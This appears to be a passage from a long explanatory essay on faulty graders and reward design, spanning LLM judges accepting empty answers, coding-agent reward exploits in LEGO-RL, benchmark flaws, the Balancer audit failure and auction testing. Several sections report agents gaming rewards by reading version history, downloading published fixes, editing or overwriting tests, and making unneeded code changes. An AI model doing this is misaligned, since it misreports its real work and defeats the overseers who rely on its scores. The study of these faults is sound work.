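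The smaller of the two new judges accepted almost none of the near-empty responses, as the table shows. The researchers had kept all ten test responses out of the training examples, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's, so it hadn't become too strict.

The larger repaired judge still accepted up to 5.4% of empty or trivial answers on one set of questions. Zhao and colleagues also note that they addressed only phrases from the start of a solution. Responses made of phrases that usually come near the end, such as a remark about checking one's work, might need further examples.

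Other remedies were less reliable. Asking a judge to reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average error from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's error from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Hiding the question from the judge, so that it saw only the response and the correct answer, worked much better in mathematics. On the primary-school problems, it reduced Qwen2.5-72B's error rate from 87.6% to zero. This may be because a judge that sees the question partly solves it, finds its own result matches the correct answer, and credits the response with that result. On a set of more open questions, hiding the question reduced the error rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs the question to understand such answers.

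### Six faulty rewards in training coding agents

Tests can also reward work that an agent didn't do, even though they aren't fooled by stock phrases as model judges are. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a system for training coding agents on repair tasks like those in SWE-bench. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the repaired software passes its tests and 0 otherwise. During development, they found six ways the reward stopped reflecting the agent's work, and measured how common four of them were before adding defences.

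| What went wrong | Incidence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the project's version history | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history until grading |
| The agent downloaded the published repair | 1.9% | Block the network with a control the agent can't change |
| The agent edited the tests | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests and undo any edits |
| The grader applied the published repair itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks and watch for more |
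| The grader needed a network connection | Not measured | Package everything the tests need |
| The software was only partly built | Not measured | Report a setup failure instead of a zero |

The incidence figures count actions, not intentions. Programmers routinely read a project's history and often add tests when they fix something. Both habits would be welcome in ordinary work, but here the history could contain the answer and the tests determined the reward.

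When the grader applied the published repair itself, an agent would have passed even if it had changed nothing. As with τ-bench, anyone using the tasks to measure ability would have counted these passes as successes. The effect on training is less obvious because it depends on how the training algorithm uses rewards.

The algorithm makes several attempts at the same task and compares them. For attempt i with reward rᵢ, it calculates

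Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + δ)

Here r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is 0.000001. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

If all the attempts pass, both rᵢ − r̄ and σ are zero. The designers added δ so that the formula gives 0 instead of the undefined 0 / 0, and the algorithm learns nothing from the group. A grader that passes everything therefore wastes computing time without reinforcing bad habits. This might not hold if an agent's edits stopped the published repair from working, because attempts that left the code alone would then pass more often and training would favour them.

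An agent that finds the answer in the version history is more harmful. Suppose one attempt out of eight does this and passes, while the other seven attempt the task honestly and fail. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the advantage A is about 2.6 for the passing attempt and −0.4 for each of the others. Training then strongly reinforces looking in the history and mildly discourages honest attempts.

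The last two rows of the table involve the reverse mistake, in which a grader that couldn't evaluate an attempt records a failure. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the average reward on a set of check tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150. The researchers traced the drop to the way the tasks were set up, though it looked as if the agent had become much worse. Only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the grader. Their system now gives no weight in training to attempts that break down this way, so a missing result counts as neither a pass nor a failure.

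Du and colleagues say that their defences deal with the failures they observed, and don't guarantee protection against others.

### When doing nothing is the right answer

Rejecting every empty answer is usually safe for mathematics questions, but in other tasks doing nothing is sometimes correct, as when an agent in τ-bench should refuse a refund. It is often correct in software maintenance too. Duplicates can make up as much as 49% of bug reports, so a programmer often finds that somebody has already fixed the fault.

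A research group at ETH Zurich built a benchmark, FixedBench, to test whether coding agents leave correct code alone. It consists of 200 tasks from a human-checked version of SWE-bench, with the correct repair already applied. The agent still received the original bug report, but the right response was to make no changes to the program's code. *Coding Agents Are 'Fixing' Correct Code* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that every major coding agent made unnecessary changes in more than a third of cases, and some in nearly two thirds.

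Training may be partly responsible. In an ordinary repair task there is always a fault to fix, so an agent that changes nothing gets zero. An agent trained only on such tasks is never rewarded for deciding that no repair is needed. Adding tasks like those in FixedBench would correct this, but if they made up most of the training set, an agent could do well by never changing anything.

Instructions can also make an agent abstain when a repair is still needed. The ETH SRI Lab found wording that encouraged agents to check whether a repair was needed without making them worse at ordinary SWE-bench tasks. The researchers then gave two models code that an earlier agent had tried and failed to repair, and asked them to fix the fault or abstain if it was already resolved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted no change in 70% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 94%, although the fault was still there every time.

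For software tasks, a grader can handle all three situations without a special rule for empty answers by running the tests on whatever code the agent leaves behind. Untouched code fails if the fault is still there and passes if somebody has already fixed it. The tests have to be able to detect the fault, and a separate check has to look for unnecessary changes, because these can pass every test.

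Customer service is harder to grade because the database looks the same whether the agent checked the ticket and refused or never replied. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of 224 tasks in workplace software such as Slack and Google Calendar, also grades agents by how they change the state of the system. That works well when the task is to create a calendar entry, since an agent that does nothing leaves no entry. When the right response is to refuse, the grader needs evidence besides the final state, such as the agent's message or a record of what it looked up.

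## Why did expert review miss cases that look obvious afterwards?

Four independent firms audited Balancer's version 2 code, yet a rounding error stayed in it from 2021 until attackers took more than $100 million in November 2025. In an audit, outside specialists examine a specific version of the code and grade each flaw they find by severity.

Balancer is a useful case because three of the firms explained within days what they had checked and what they had left out. They sell reviews, so they had reason to describe their own work favorably. But parts of their accounts reflect badly on them, and outsiders can check many of the dates and scopes against Balancer's published list of its reviews.

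### Balancer's reviews

The table combines that list with the firms' accounts and omits reviews of other components. Attackers mostly drained what Balancer calls composable stable pools.

| Review ended | Firm | What it covered | Bearing on the later loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Central vault, weighted and stable pools | The rounding did no harm in these pools |
| April 2021 | Trail of Bits | The same components | Flaw not yet present, but similar ones found |
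| September 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Changes to stable pools and their mathematics | Vulnerable pool types outside the scope |
| October 2021 | Trail of Bits | Linear pools and an early version of the drained pools | Rounding problem reported, severity "undetermined" |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits | Composable stable pools | Shared mathematics library excluded |
| September 2022 | Certora | Composable stable pools | Solvency proved, but not the effect of repeated swaps |

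### A rounding error of unknown importance

In October 2021, Trail of Bits noticed that Balancer's linear pools used a shared library of price calculations in a way that could round in the wrong direction. The reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone could profit from this in the pools as configured. They marked the severity "undetermined" and recommended fuzzing, or testing the code with many generated inputs. The firm now says attackers used the same vulnerability four years later.

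To rate the error's severity correctly, reviewers would have had to find most of the attack, because an attacker could gain almost nothing from the error without first nearly emptying a pool.

Auditors often grade a flaw by combining its likelihood with its impact, so a flaw that could be very costly can get a low grade. Cantina, another security company, reviewed a Balancer pool called ReCLAMM and found that a trader could profit from a round trip on thinly traded pairs, at the expense of the people who had supplied the tokens. It rated the impact high, the likelihood low and the overall severity low. Balancer fixed the flaw anyway. Years earlier, OpenZeppelin had also given a low grade to a finding that rounding errors in Balancer's first version didn't always favour the pool.

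There is a decent argument for such grades. *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier survey of about 23,000 contracts that academic tools had flagged as vulnerable, of which attackers had exploited just under 2%. If auditors' doubtful findings were exploited at a similar rate, developers would have to fix about fifty to prevent one attack.

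But fifty fixes may be cheap compared with one large loss. A finding with a 1% chance of costing $120 million has an expected cost of $1.2 million, far more than the cost of changing the direction of a rounding step before launch. The likelihood of an unusual state is also hard to judge when an optimiser can cause it. Ordinary trading would seldom have emptied a Balancer pool, but an attacker could do it on purpose.

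### What the scopes left out

When Trail of Bits reviewed the composable stable pools in 2022, the agreed scope excluded the math library. This probably seemed reasonable because OpenZeppelin had reviewed changes to the library a year earlier.

The exclusion may not fully explain the miss. According to Brener and colleagues at OpenZeppelin, the faulty rounding was in a scaling step that prepared a trader's request for the price calculation. A reviewer could have questioned that step without opening the library, but seeing why it mattered would have been harder because the library turned the small error into a wrong price.

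OpenZeppelin's second audit ran from 23 August to 10 September 2021. Balancer's developers added linear pools to the code on 1 September and the forerunner of the composable stable pools on 20 September. Neither was in the audit's scope. The old rounding step was dangerous only when combined with exchange rates, which the new pools used.

Hiring several firms doesn't necessarily cover such combinations. Suppose a system has ten components, and two firms review five each. Together they read every component, but each firm sees only 10 of the 45 possible pairs, which leaves 25 pairs that neither firm examines. Brener and colleagues recommend keeping at least one firm on for the long term to follow how the parts change. OpenZeppelin sells that service, but the argument fits what happened.

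### A correct proof of too little

Certora spent three months on the composable stable pools in 2022. The company used formal verification, which proves mathematically that code has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) reports that the code was correct "with respect to the formal rules" that the two companies had written.

Two of those rules concerned solvency. Users' shares in a pool could never add up to more than the pool's recorded total, and nobody could create new shares without adding assets. According to Certora's later explanation, both remained true during the attack because neither limited what a series of swaps could do.

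For example, suppose a pool has 100 shares and 100 tokens, and a trader makes several swaps that remove 10 tokens without paying for them. The users' shares still add up to 100, and nobody has created any, so both rules hold. But each share is now backed by 0.9 tokens instead of 1.

Certora has since named two properties that would have exposed the flaw, and the example breaks both. Swapping one token for another and back should never leave a trader with more than they started with, and no operation should lower the value of a share.

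Writing down these properties in 2022 might not have been enough. Certora says simplifying the pool's mathematics made the proofs easier but could hide small rounding errors. Even for Balancer's version 3, Certora could prove the round-trip property only for a simplified pool. But it also says it routinely proves similar properties for lending services, so the idea wasn't unusual.

### A threat that grew

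Trail of Bits adds that few people in 2021 considered rounding a serious risk. The largest thefts that year involved stolen keys, faulty access controls and compromised websites. The firm rated the arithmetic of Balancer's linear pools "Moderate" at the time, but says it would now rate code without a thorough rounding strategy "Weak".

Later events support this explanation, though it is convenient for the reviewers. Hundred Finance lost its money to a rounding flaw in April 2023, as did Sonne Finance in May 2024. After Hundred's loss, Balancer and its reviewers had about two and a half years to reopen the 2021 finding and ask again whether rounding could matter in a nearly empty pool. An ordinary audit ends when the firm delivers its report, so nobody has the job of regrading old findings when attackers learn something new. Trail of Bits now advises developers to revisit their tests after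 every new kind of attack.

### How often was the flaw inside an audit's scope?

Two studies from 2026 suggest that Balancer's trouble with scope is common. In *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026) examined 135 security incidents from the first half of the year. They found earlier public audits for 68 of the affected projects and compared each audit's scope with the route the attacker took. The route was outside the scope of every audit in 46 cases and within the scope of at least one in 20. The evidence was unclear in the other 2.

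The outside cases made up 94.4% of the money lost in the 68 incidents. Two thefts dominate that figure, and without them the share is 72.1%. Both involved compromised systems or signing authority outside the contract code. For the 20 inside cases, the closest audit was between 3 and 56 months old, with a median of 18 months. That is consistent with threats growing after a review, but the evidence is weak because the study doesn't give audit ages for projects that weren't attacked.

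*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) covers a longer period, from January 2022 to March 2026. Of its 218 incidents, 105 affected projects with at least one public audit. Beyer judged that nine of the twelve largest of these fell outside what a conventional audit examines. Across all 218 incidents, about half of the losses came from stolen keys, phishing and other attacks that reading the contract would not have revealed.

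The failure rate of audits depends on how many projects had audits, so the figure of 105 out of 218 isn't enough to calculate it. Suppose there are 1,000 projects and 100 attacks, 48 of them on audited projects. If 800 projects had audits, attackers hit 6% of the audited projects and 26% of the others. If only 300 did, the rates are 16% and about 7%, and audits look useless or even harmful. Neither study has the total number of audited projects, and both say that their data can't show whether audits work.

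A finding that most losses were out of scope also suits the companies that some of the researchers work for. Beyer works for an audit firm, and two of the three people who wrote the other study work for ack3, which sells reviews that include a scan beyond the agreed scope.

Counting audits can also mislead when some of them predate the faulty code. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues write in *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* that a calculation error in Compound survived nine rounds of auditing and formal verification. They appear to mean the reward error of September 2021. If so, an update introduced the faulty comparison, and any of the nine reviews that ended before that update couldn't have caught it.

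### What automated tools could have found

Chaliasos and colleagues tested whether existing tools would have caught 127 real attacks that exploited contract code or the design of a DeFi service. The attacks caused $2.3 billion in losses. The researchers considered 75 tools, chose five that ran without human input, and gave each up to an hour per contract.

| | Attacks | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks studied | 127 | $2,332 million |
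| Type of flaw that at least one tool could recognise | 32 | $272 million |
| Flaw actually detected | 11 | $150 million |

All 11 were reentrancy flaws, in which an outside program calls back into a contract before the contract has updated its records. Of the five tools, Slither found all 11 and three found none. The tools also produced many warnings about flaws that nobody had exploited. The comparison slightly understates the fuzzer's ability, because fuzzers usually need tuning for each contract and this one failed to run on some.

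Another 47 attacks involved missing checks or faulty logic. Chaliasos and colleagues think that tools which test properties written by people might have prevented them, but they didn't run such tools to check. These tools can miss a flaw if nobody thinks of the right property to test, as Certora's experience with Balancer shows. In a survey of 22 auditors by Chaliasos and colleagues, 48% used a tool of this kind, and about three quarters spent no more than a fifth of their time on security tools.

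Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result from a different sample. They studied 516 serious flaws from 2021 and 2022, most of them from public contests in which auditors compete for rewards. Of the 385 that an outside attacker could have used against a contract, almost 80% were of a type that none of 37 published tools could detect, even if every tool worked perfectly.

One boundary case occurred in a token contract belonging to Redacted Cartel, where a request to move zero tokens could give one user another user's spending permission. Several rounds of auditing missed the bug before a researcher reported it for a reward of $560,000. The code was formally valid, so reviewers had to know what the permissions meant to see that it updated the wrong one.

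### Flaws in AI benchmarks

Benchmark designers face much the same difficulty when they check their own graders. Zhu and colleagues, who tried the do-nothing agent on τ-bench, also surveyed ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks, which an agent could pass without the skill being tested or fail despite having it. Seven had graders whose results didn't reliably reflect success. In eight cases, the designers hadn't acknowledged weaknesses in the benchmark's design or implementation.

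Some of these faults resemble Balancer's. People had checked the tests in SWE-bench Verified by hand, yet fixing the remaining gaps changed 24% of the top 50 positions on its leaderboard. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer. After its release, changes to website layouts broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section, which made one leading agent's score there 28 percentage points too low.

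The survey doesn't show how common such flaws are in general. Zhu and colleagues chose well-known benchmarks with public code and based their checklist partly on problems researchers had already documented in some of them, so the checklist will tend to find those same problems. Still, AI companies used these benchmarks to report progress, so one might have expected them to be among the better ones.

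### Where review worked

In April 2021, before the vulnerable code existed, Trail of Bits fuzzed an early version of Balancer and found several rounding errors similar to the one that attackers later used. Its report included an appendix on how to handle rounding throughout the code. The reviewers therefore had a suitable method and understood the danger more than four years before the attack, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why the later flaw was missed.

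Trail of Bits and Certora both confirmed that Balancer's version 3 didn't have the flaw. Its designers had replaced the composable pools with something simpler and set an explicit rounding direction for every calculation. It isn't clear how much review contributed, since a simpler design has fewer places for such errors, and version 3, being newer, had faced attackers for less time.

Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) gives more direct evidence that reviewers helped. It describes a six-week review that found 21 issues, including three, all graded "high", that could have let someone drain the central vault. The reviewers graded the finding that swaps accepted an input of zero "undetermined", and one about rounding that could create extra shares "informational". Small and empty inputs were evidently still hard to grade three years after the linear pools.

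Zhang and colleagues argue that auditing works particularly well on accounting errors. These errors made up 27% of the contest flaws that tools couldn't detect, but only 3 of the 35 comparable flaws (9%) in contracts already in use. Price manipulation made up 6% of the contest flaws and 34% of those in contracts already in use. These figures are consistent with auditors removing accounting errors before launch and missing more of the other flaws, though 35 cases is a small sample.

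### Hindsight and the missing successes

Once attackers have used a flaw, people read the old report knowing which finding mattered, but in 2021 that finding was one of many. Beyer collected 23,818 published audit findings and classed 562 of them as precision or rounding errors. Auditors had graded about 60% of all the findings "low" or "informational". A developer who had dealt with dozens of harmless rounding warnings would have had little reason to single out the next one.

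Statements made before a loss are a fairer test of whether people could have foreseen it than explanations given afterwards. By that test, Balancer's developers and reviewers have only a partial excuse in the fact that the flaw is easier to see in hindsight. A comment in the code had described the condition under which the rounding would become unsafe, and Trail of Bits had described the problem in writing. FERC had also worried about trades made only to collect a credit, long before anyone at City Power thought of making them. In these cases somebody had foreseen the danger, and the failure was in not acting on it.

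Successful reviews also distort the record because they leave little public trace. If auditors caught 95 of every 100 boundary cases before launch, a collection of losses would contain only the other five, and each would look like a review failure. Brener and colleagues say that OpenZeppelin alone has found more than 700 critical or high-severity flaws before launch, by the company's own count. Nobody can know how many of those flaws an attacker would have noticed.

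Selection also affects the studies of tools. Four of the five tools that Chaliasos and colleagues tested can detect integer overflow, the error behind Truebit's loss, but overflow caused none of the 127 attacks they studied. They take this as a sign that the tools target the wrong flaws. It could also mean that tools and newer versions of Solidity had removed most overflows before launch. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that developers may have fixed the easily detected flaws in their sample before any contest began.

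Some records of successful reviews exist. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (Groce, Feist and colleagues, 2019) analyzes 246 defects from 23 professional audits. OpenZeppelin's yearly collection of security cases used to cover only attacks, but now includes flaws found through audits, contests and rewards (OpenZeppelin, 2026).

The contests also allow a rough estimate of how many flaws reviewers miss. About 54 of every 100 serious flaws in Zhang and colleagues' contest data were found by only one auditor, and about 22 by exactly two. Anne Chao's formula, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed, squares the number of species seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. Here that gives 54² / (2 × 22), or about 66 missed flaws for every 100 found, so the contests would have caught around 60%. The estimate assumes that auditors search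 independently and report whatever they find. The contests paid less for flaws that many people reported, which encouraged auditors to look for unusual ones, so the true number of missed flaws may be lower.

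## Which checks find such cases before launch?

Certora's proofs about Balancer were correct, but they did not cover the important question of whether a trader could profit by swapping tokens back and forth. Most review practices are ways to make sure that someone asks such a question or that a computer checks thousands of them. Their costs vary widely, and there is little public evidence that some of them have caught anything.

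### Trying the values at the limits

In boundary-value testing, a programmer looks up the smallest and largest values a rule should accept, then tests each one along with the values just below and above it. For a form that accepts ages from 18 to 65, the tests are 17, 18, 19, 64, 65 and 66. Programmers often write "more than" where they mean "at least", and the two give different results only at the limit.

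The prize pot pays a player 100 × p / (p + q) dollars, where p is the player's points and q is everyone else's combined points. The obvious lower limit for both p and q is zero.

| p | q | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 475 | $5 |
| 0 | 1 | $0 |
| 1 | 1 | $50 |
| 1 | 0 | $100 |
| 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| −1 | 2 | −$100 |
| −1 | 1 | Undefined |

This takes a few minutes and finds both of the odd evenings from the first section. It also shows that if the organiser allows penalties, the payout is undefined whenever the points add up to zero, even though people came and played.

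The number of combinations to test rises quickly with the number of inputs. Ten inputs with three test values each have 59,049 combinations, so testers usually change one input at a time and miss faults that occur only when several inputs have unusual values at once. Balancer's flaw, for example, required an almost empty pool, a token with an exchange rate and a small trade.

Some limits are also hard to spot because users never enter them. Compound's reward error appeared when a market's meter was exactly at its starting value. A test on a market that had never paid rewards would probably have exposed the error, but the tester would have had to know that such a market was a special case. Published accounts of the failures described so far don't credit boundary-value testing with finding any of them, perhaps because programmers who find a fault this way fix it without writing about it.

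### Writing down what must stay true

An invariant is a property that must hold after every operation. Trail of Bits advises DeFi developers to start listing their rounding invariants while still designing the system, and to justify each one with an informal proof or explanation. A later programmer can then check whether the reason still applies. Balancer's developers had written a comment explaining when the rounding would be safe, but they had no test that failed when the condition changed.

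Suppose the organiser of the prize pot pays whole dollars and rounds each share to the nearest one. Two invariants seem reasonable:

- The payouts never add up to more than $100, because that is all the organiser has put up.
- Nobody gains by entering under several names, because the pot should reward points and not entries.

Rounding each player's share of a $100 pot to whole dollars fails two checks, because total payouts can exceed the pot and a player can gain by splitting points among several names. If six players have equal points, each is due $16.67 but receives $17, so the organiser pays $102. A player with 24 of the evening's 500 points is due $4.80 and receives $5. If that player splits the points equally among eight names, each name is due 60 cents but receives $1, for a total of $8.

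Rounding down fixes both problems. The six players then get $16 each, and the eight names get nothing. But the organiser has to decide what to do with the leftover money, and an honest player with 4 of the 500 points also gets nothing.

Writing invariants costs mostly thinking time. The practice misses whatever nobody thinks to write down, as Certora's two solvency rules did at Balancer.

### Going there and back

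A round-trip test, which suits many systems, checks that nobody gains by doing something and then reversing it. Certora says such a test would have exposed Balancer's flaw, and Cantina found a profitable round trip in the ReCLAMM pool. In reinforcement learning, potential-based shaping builds the same property into the bonus.

A simple version of the test can miss a rounding error. Suppose the pool from the smart contract section, where a pear is worth 1.1 apples, rounds down to whole apples on both purchases and sales. A user who buys 10 pears at once pays 11 apples and gets 11 back by selling them together, so the pool passes. But a user who buys the pears one at a time pays only 1 apple for each, or 10 in total, and gains an apple by selling them together for 11. The tester therefore has to vary the number and size of the trades in each direction.

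Fees can hide the gain too. If the pool charges 0.1% per trade, a round trip with 10,000 apples costs the user about 20, which more than cancels a rounding gain of 1. A tester can set the fee to zero, or use amounts so small that the fee hardly matters.

The test also needs to cover every firm whose money is involved. Gu made a profit on round-trip trades with himself, but the exchange's accounts would not have shown his gain because another firm had paid the fee. Some failures involve no round trip. At MakerDAO, a bid of zero was enough to take the ether, and Compound's users collected their excess reward in a single step.

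### Generated tests and proofs

Trail of Bits considers fuzzing the most effective way to test invariants about rounding. The firm develops fuzzers, so it has an interest in saying so. But its fuzzer Echidna found errors in Balancer's early code, which is one of the few published cases of a tool finding this sort of fault before attackers did.

Whether the fuzzer finds the fault depends on how it generates inputs. If it picks p and q for the prize pot independently, each a whole number from 0 to 500, q will be zero in about one trial in 500. At that rate, 10,000 trials will produce the lone player about 20 times. If the fuzzer instead simulates forty players, each with a random score from 0 to 25, the chance that one player's 39 opponents all score zero is one in 26³⁹, or roughly one in 10⁵⁵. The second fuzzer looks more realistic but will practically never find the fault. KernelBench's narrow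 tests had a similar weakness.

A fuzzer also doesn't measure how serious the failures it finds are, so reviewers still face the grading problem that Trail of Bits had with Balancer's linear pools. Fuzz tests need upkeep too, but according to Trail of Bits, developers commonly build a set and then stop maintaining it, so a function that correctly rounded up still passes after an update makes rounding down correct. The firm thinks a well-maintained set with the right invariants would help catch such a change.

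Formal verification doesn't require reviewers to choose test inputs, because a proof covers every value in the stated range, including a nearly empty pool. But a realistic pool can be too complex for the proof software. When that happened with Balancer's version 3, Certora added ordinary tests and proved the round-trip rule for a simplified pool. Certora concedes that the rule "does not exclude all exploit scenarios" but says it makes them highly unlikely. Whether that holds for the real pool depends on how closely the simplified one resembles it. Trail of Bits suggests fuzzing the parts that a proof has simplified, which seems the natural way to combine fuzzing and proofs.

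### Checking the tests themselves

Tests can pass because the code is right or because the tests are weak. Mutation testing is meant to show which. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing "greater than" with "at least", and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, either the change doesn't affect what the program does or no test checks that behaviour.

Compound's error was a comparison of this kind. If its tests had passed with either symbol, a programmer would have had reason to ask what should happen when the two numbers are equal. Running the line in a test would not have prompted this question, because the comparison works correctly for most markets. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have published such a trial on Compound's code.

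Trail of Bits recommends mutation testing for finding blind spots but gives no figures for its results. Each change made to the code requires another run of the tests, so 500 changes to code with two minutes of tests take about 17 hours on one machine. Someone then has to review the changes that the tests didn't catch, many of which may be harmless. The method also alters only existing code, so it can miss checks that were never written. Euler's donation function lacked a check on the donor's debts, and changing the surrounding lines wouldn't necessarily have drawn attention to the omission.

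### Agents that do nothing

The easiest way to test a grader is often to run an agent that stops immediately. This requires no model, and Zhu and colleagues found 19 faulty tasks in τ-bench's airline section this way. Running an agent that answers at random is also useful as a baseline. It will get about 25% of four-option questions right, which makes a real model's score of 30% much less impressive.

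Reviewers can also use the test to check a repair. Suppose the organiser splits the prize pot equally on evenings when nobody scores. Forty players who do nothing then receive $2.50 each, the same as the average payout on a busy evening, so as a group they have no reason to play. An agreement to do nothing might not last, since the first player to score a point would take all $100. If the organiser instead carries the pot over to the following week, players who do nothing receive nothing that evening, but a lone player could win a larger pot later.

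Testing with a do-nothing agent exposes only graders that reward inaction. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark based on freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the tests without the password and score 100% while completing no jobs. A do-nothing agent would have failed every task, so the grader would have appeared sound.

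The opposite test runs an agent that is certain to do the task correctly, usually a program the designers write using the known answers. If it fails, the task is impossible or the grader is wrong. This would be a good way to catch τ-bench tasks with mistaken answer keys, provided the program's writer didn't copy the same mistake.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues combined such tests into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience of building benchmarks. One part of the checklist covers whether an agent needs the skill being tested to pass a task, another covers whether the grader's result matches real success, and a third covers what the designers tell readers about the benchmark's weaknesses.

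Many of the items are specific. Designers should clear all data from the previous task before starting the next one, because KernelBench had left correct answers in the graphics processor's memory. A grader that searches for a phrase should check for the word "not" before it. A grader that compares states should also check files the agent had no reason to touch. Designers should investigate odd patterns in trial runs. Easy tasks that agents fail may be impossible, and agents that pass only the hard tasks may have found a shortcut.

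The best evidence for the checklist comes from CVE-Bench, the test of attacks on websites, which Zhu and colleagues revised while it was still in development. They report that applying the checklist reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Most or all of that reduction appears to come from repairing the grader that relied on the database log.

The designers found a second fault by running trial attacks. In one type of task, an agent had to make a website contact a forbidden server. The agents kept succeeding because the server was on the same network, so they could reach it themselves. Once the designers blocked that route, success rates fell by 10%.

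Cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement, but CVE-Bench is a single benchmark, and Zhu and Kang had also helped build it. The result doesn't show how much the checklist would help a team using it for the first time. Working through the checklist also takes more effort than running a do-nothing agent. Some items require judgment, such as whether a task is complex enough to rule out lucky guesses, and two reviewers could answer differently.

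### Rewards that prefer a crash

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward function before training. The paper applies the checks to 19 publications about reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examines ten in detail.

One check tests whether a reward function ranks two outcomes the way almost everybody would. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both totals for nine of the ten reward functions they examined, and seven of those gave the crash the higher reward.

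It is easy to accidentally write a reward function that scores crashing higher than staying parked. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each percent of the route it completes and loses 20 points for a crash. Staying parked earns 0 points, while crashing halfway earns 50 − 20, or 30.

Raising the penalty to 150 points puts the crash at −100 and fixes the ranking. The next check asks how much risk the function accepts. If G is the total reward for an outcome and p is the chance of arriving safely, driving and staying parked are equally good when

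G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

If parking scores 0, arriving scores 100 and crashing scores −100, p is one half. The function would then score driving above parking even for a car that crashes on nearly every second trip. On a 10 km route, that car would drive one full trip and half of another per crash, or about 15 km. The designer would need a crash penalty of about a million points to require 100,000 km between crashes.

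Under even the strictest of the nine published reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. The drunk driver's crash rate is a rough estimate, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine functions was for a racing video game, where real road safety is the wrong standard.

Knox and colleagues also looked for rewards that encourage a way of driving instead of measuring its results, and found them in 13 of the 19 publications. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten publications they studied closely had such rewards, and none of the eight separated them from the reward for the task itself.

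A huge penalty for crashing can teach a car that is still learning never to leave the parking space, because parking really is the better choice for a car that drives badly. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that can already drive reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The final reward function should still reflect the risk that people would accept on a real road.

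Comparing outcomes this way takes only a little arithmetic if the designer has described the reward fully. Only one of the ten publications gave a full description, so Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers behind the others. The comparisons are less useful where people disagree about which outcome is better, and a reviewer still has to think of a revealing pair of outcomes.

They also saw no catastrophic loopholes in what the cars had learned, but all eight research groups that described their methods had adjusted the reward until the car behaved acceptably. This removes the faults that appeared in those trials, but a longer training run or a better algorithm might still expose others.

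### Paying people to beat the auction

Because auction designers can't calculate how every bidder will behave, they can test an auction by paying people to bid in trial runs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has used such trials since before its first spectrum sale in 1994.

Economists caught one boundary case in that sale by analysing the rules before launch. The FCC planned to sell many licences at once over a series of rounds. McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie explain in *The Greatest Auction in History* that each bidder would do best to wait until the others had finished, and if everybody waited there would be no bids. To prevent this, Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson proposed the activity rule, which makes bidders compete in every round for a set share of the licences they hope to win. If the share is 50%, a bidder that wants twelve licences must have the leading bid or make a new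 one on at least six.

Laboratory tests found a different kind of fault, one in the auction software. Plott (1997), in *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds*, describes using experiments to compare possible rules, develop the software and help manage the first FCC auctions. According to Nadin (2008), in *Auctioning off the FCC's Crown Jewels*, Plott's tests revealed the flaw shortly before bidding was due to start. Plott and a student, Antonio Rangel, supplied a manual system as a backup.

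The FCC published unusually full records of a later trial, held at the University of Arizona in August 2000. The agency wanted to let companies bid on packages of licences, which makes the winners much harder to work out. Cybernomics' *Plans and Procedures for the Experimental Testing of the FCC Package Bidding* sets out the plan. Each student received a private value for every licence and earned the difference between that value and the price, plus a bounty for every software error they found. A second program, using different mathematical software, recalculated the winners.

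One set of private values was titled "Boundary Case". In it, a single bidder valued all twelve licences together at 1,920, while the highest values for the separate licences added up to 1,838. Cybernomics probably wanted a close contest between one large bid and many small ones.

The FCC's *Package Bidding System Arizona Test Results* describes a test in which ten students played 20 bidders and placed 6,860 bids over 26 rounds. The test produced nearly thirty observations, from drop-down boxes of uneven sizes to possible faults in how the software applied the rules. For example, renewing a losing bid seemed to count as activity, which might have let a bidder satisfy the activity rule without offering more money. The FCC listed the observations without filtering them, so some may have been misunderstandings.

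After the rules changed, Cybernomics ran a second trial that December with new private values and limited budgets. The FCC's *Test Results Report* found that the winning revenue matched an independent calculation in every round but one. The exception occurred after a member of the FCC's team accidentally became a provisional winner. When an administrator tried to remove the bid, the system recorded a round in which some licences had no winner.

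Testers can have conflicts of interest. RCR Wireless' *High-school students test auction software* reports that the FCC switched from graduate students to high-school students because it thought the graduate students' universities wanted to sell advice to bidders in the real auction. The FCC's *Auction Test Data* also lists a 2001 trial in which all the bidders were programs.

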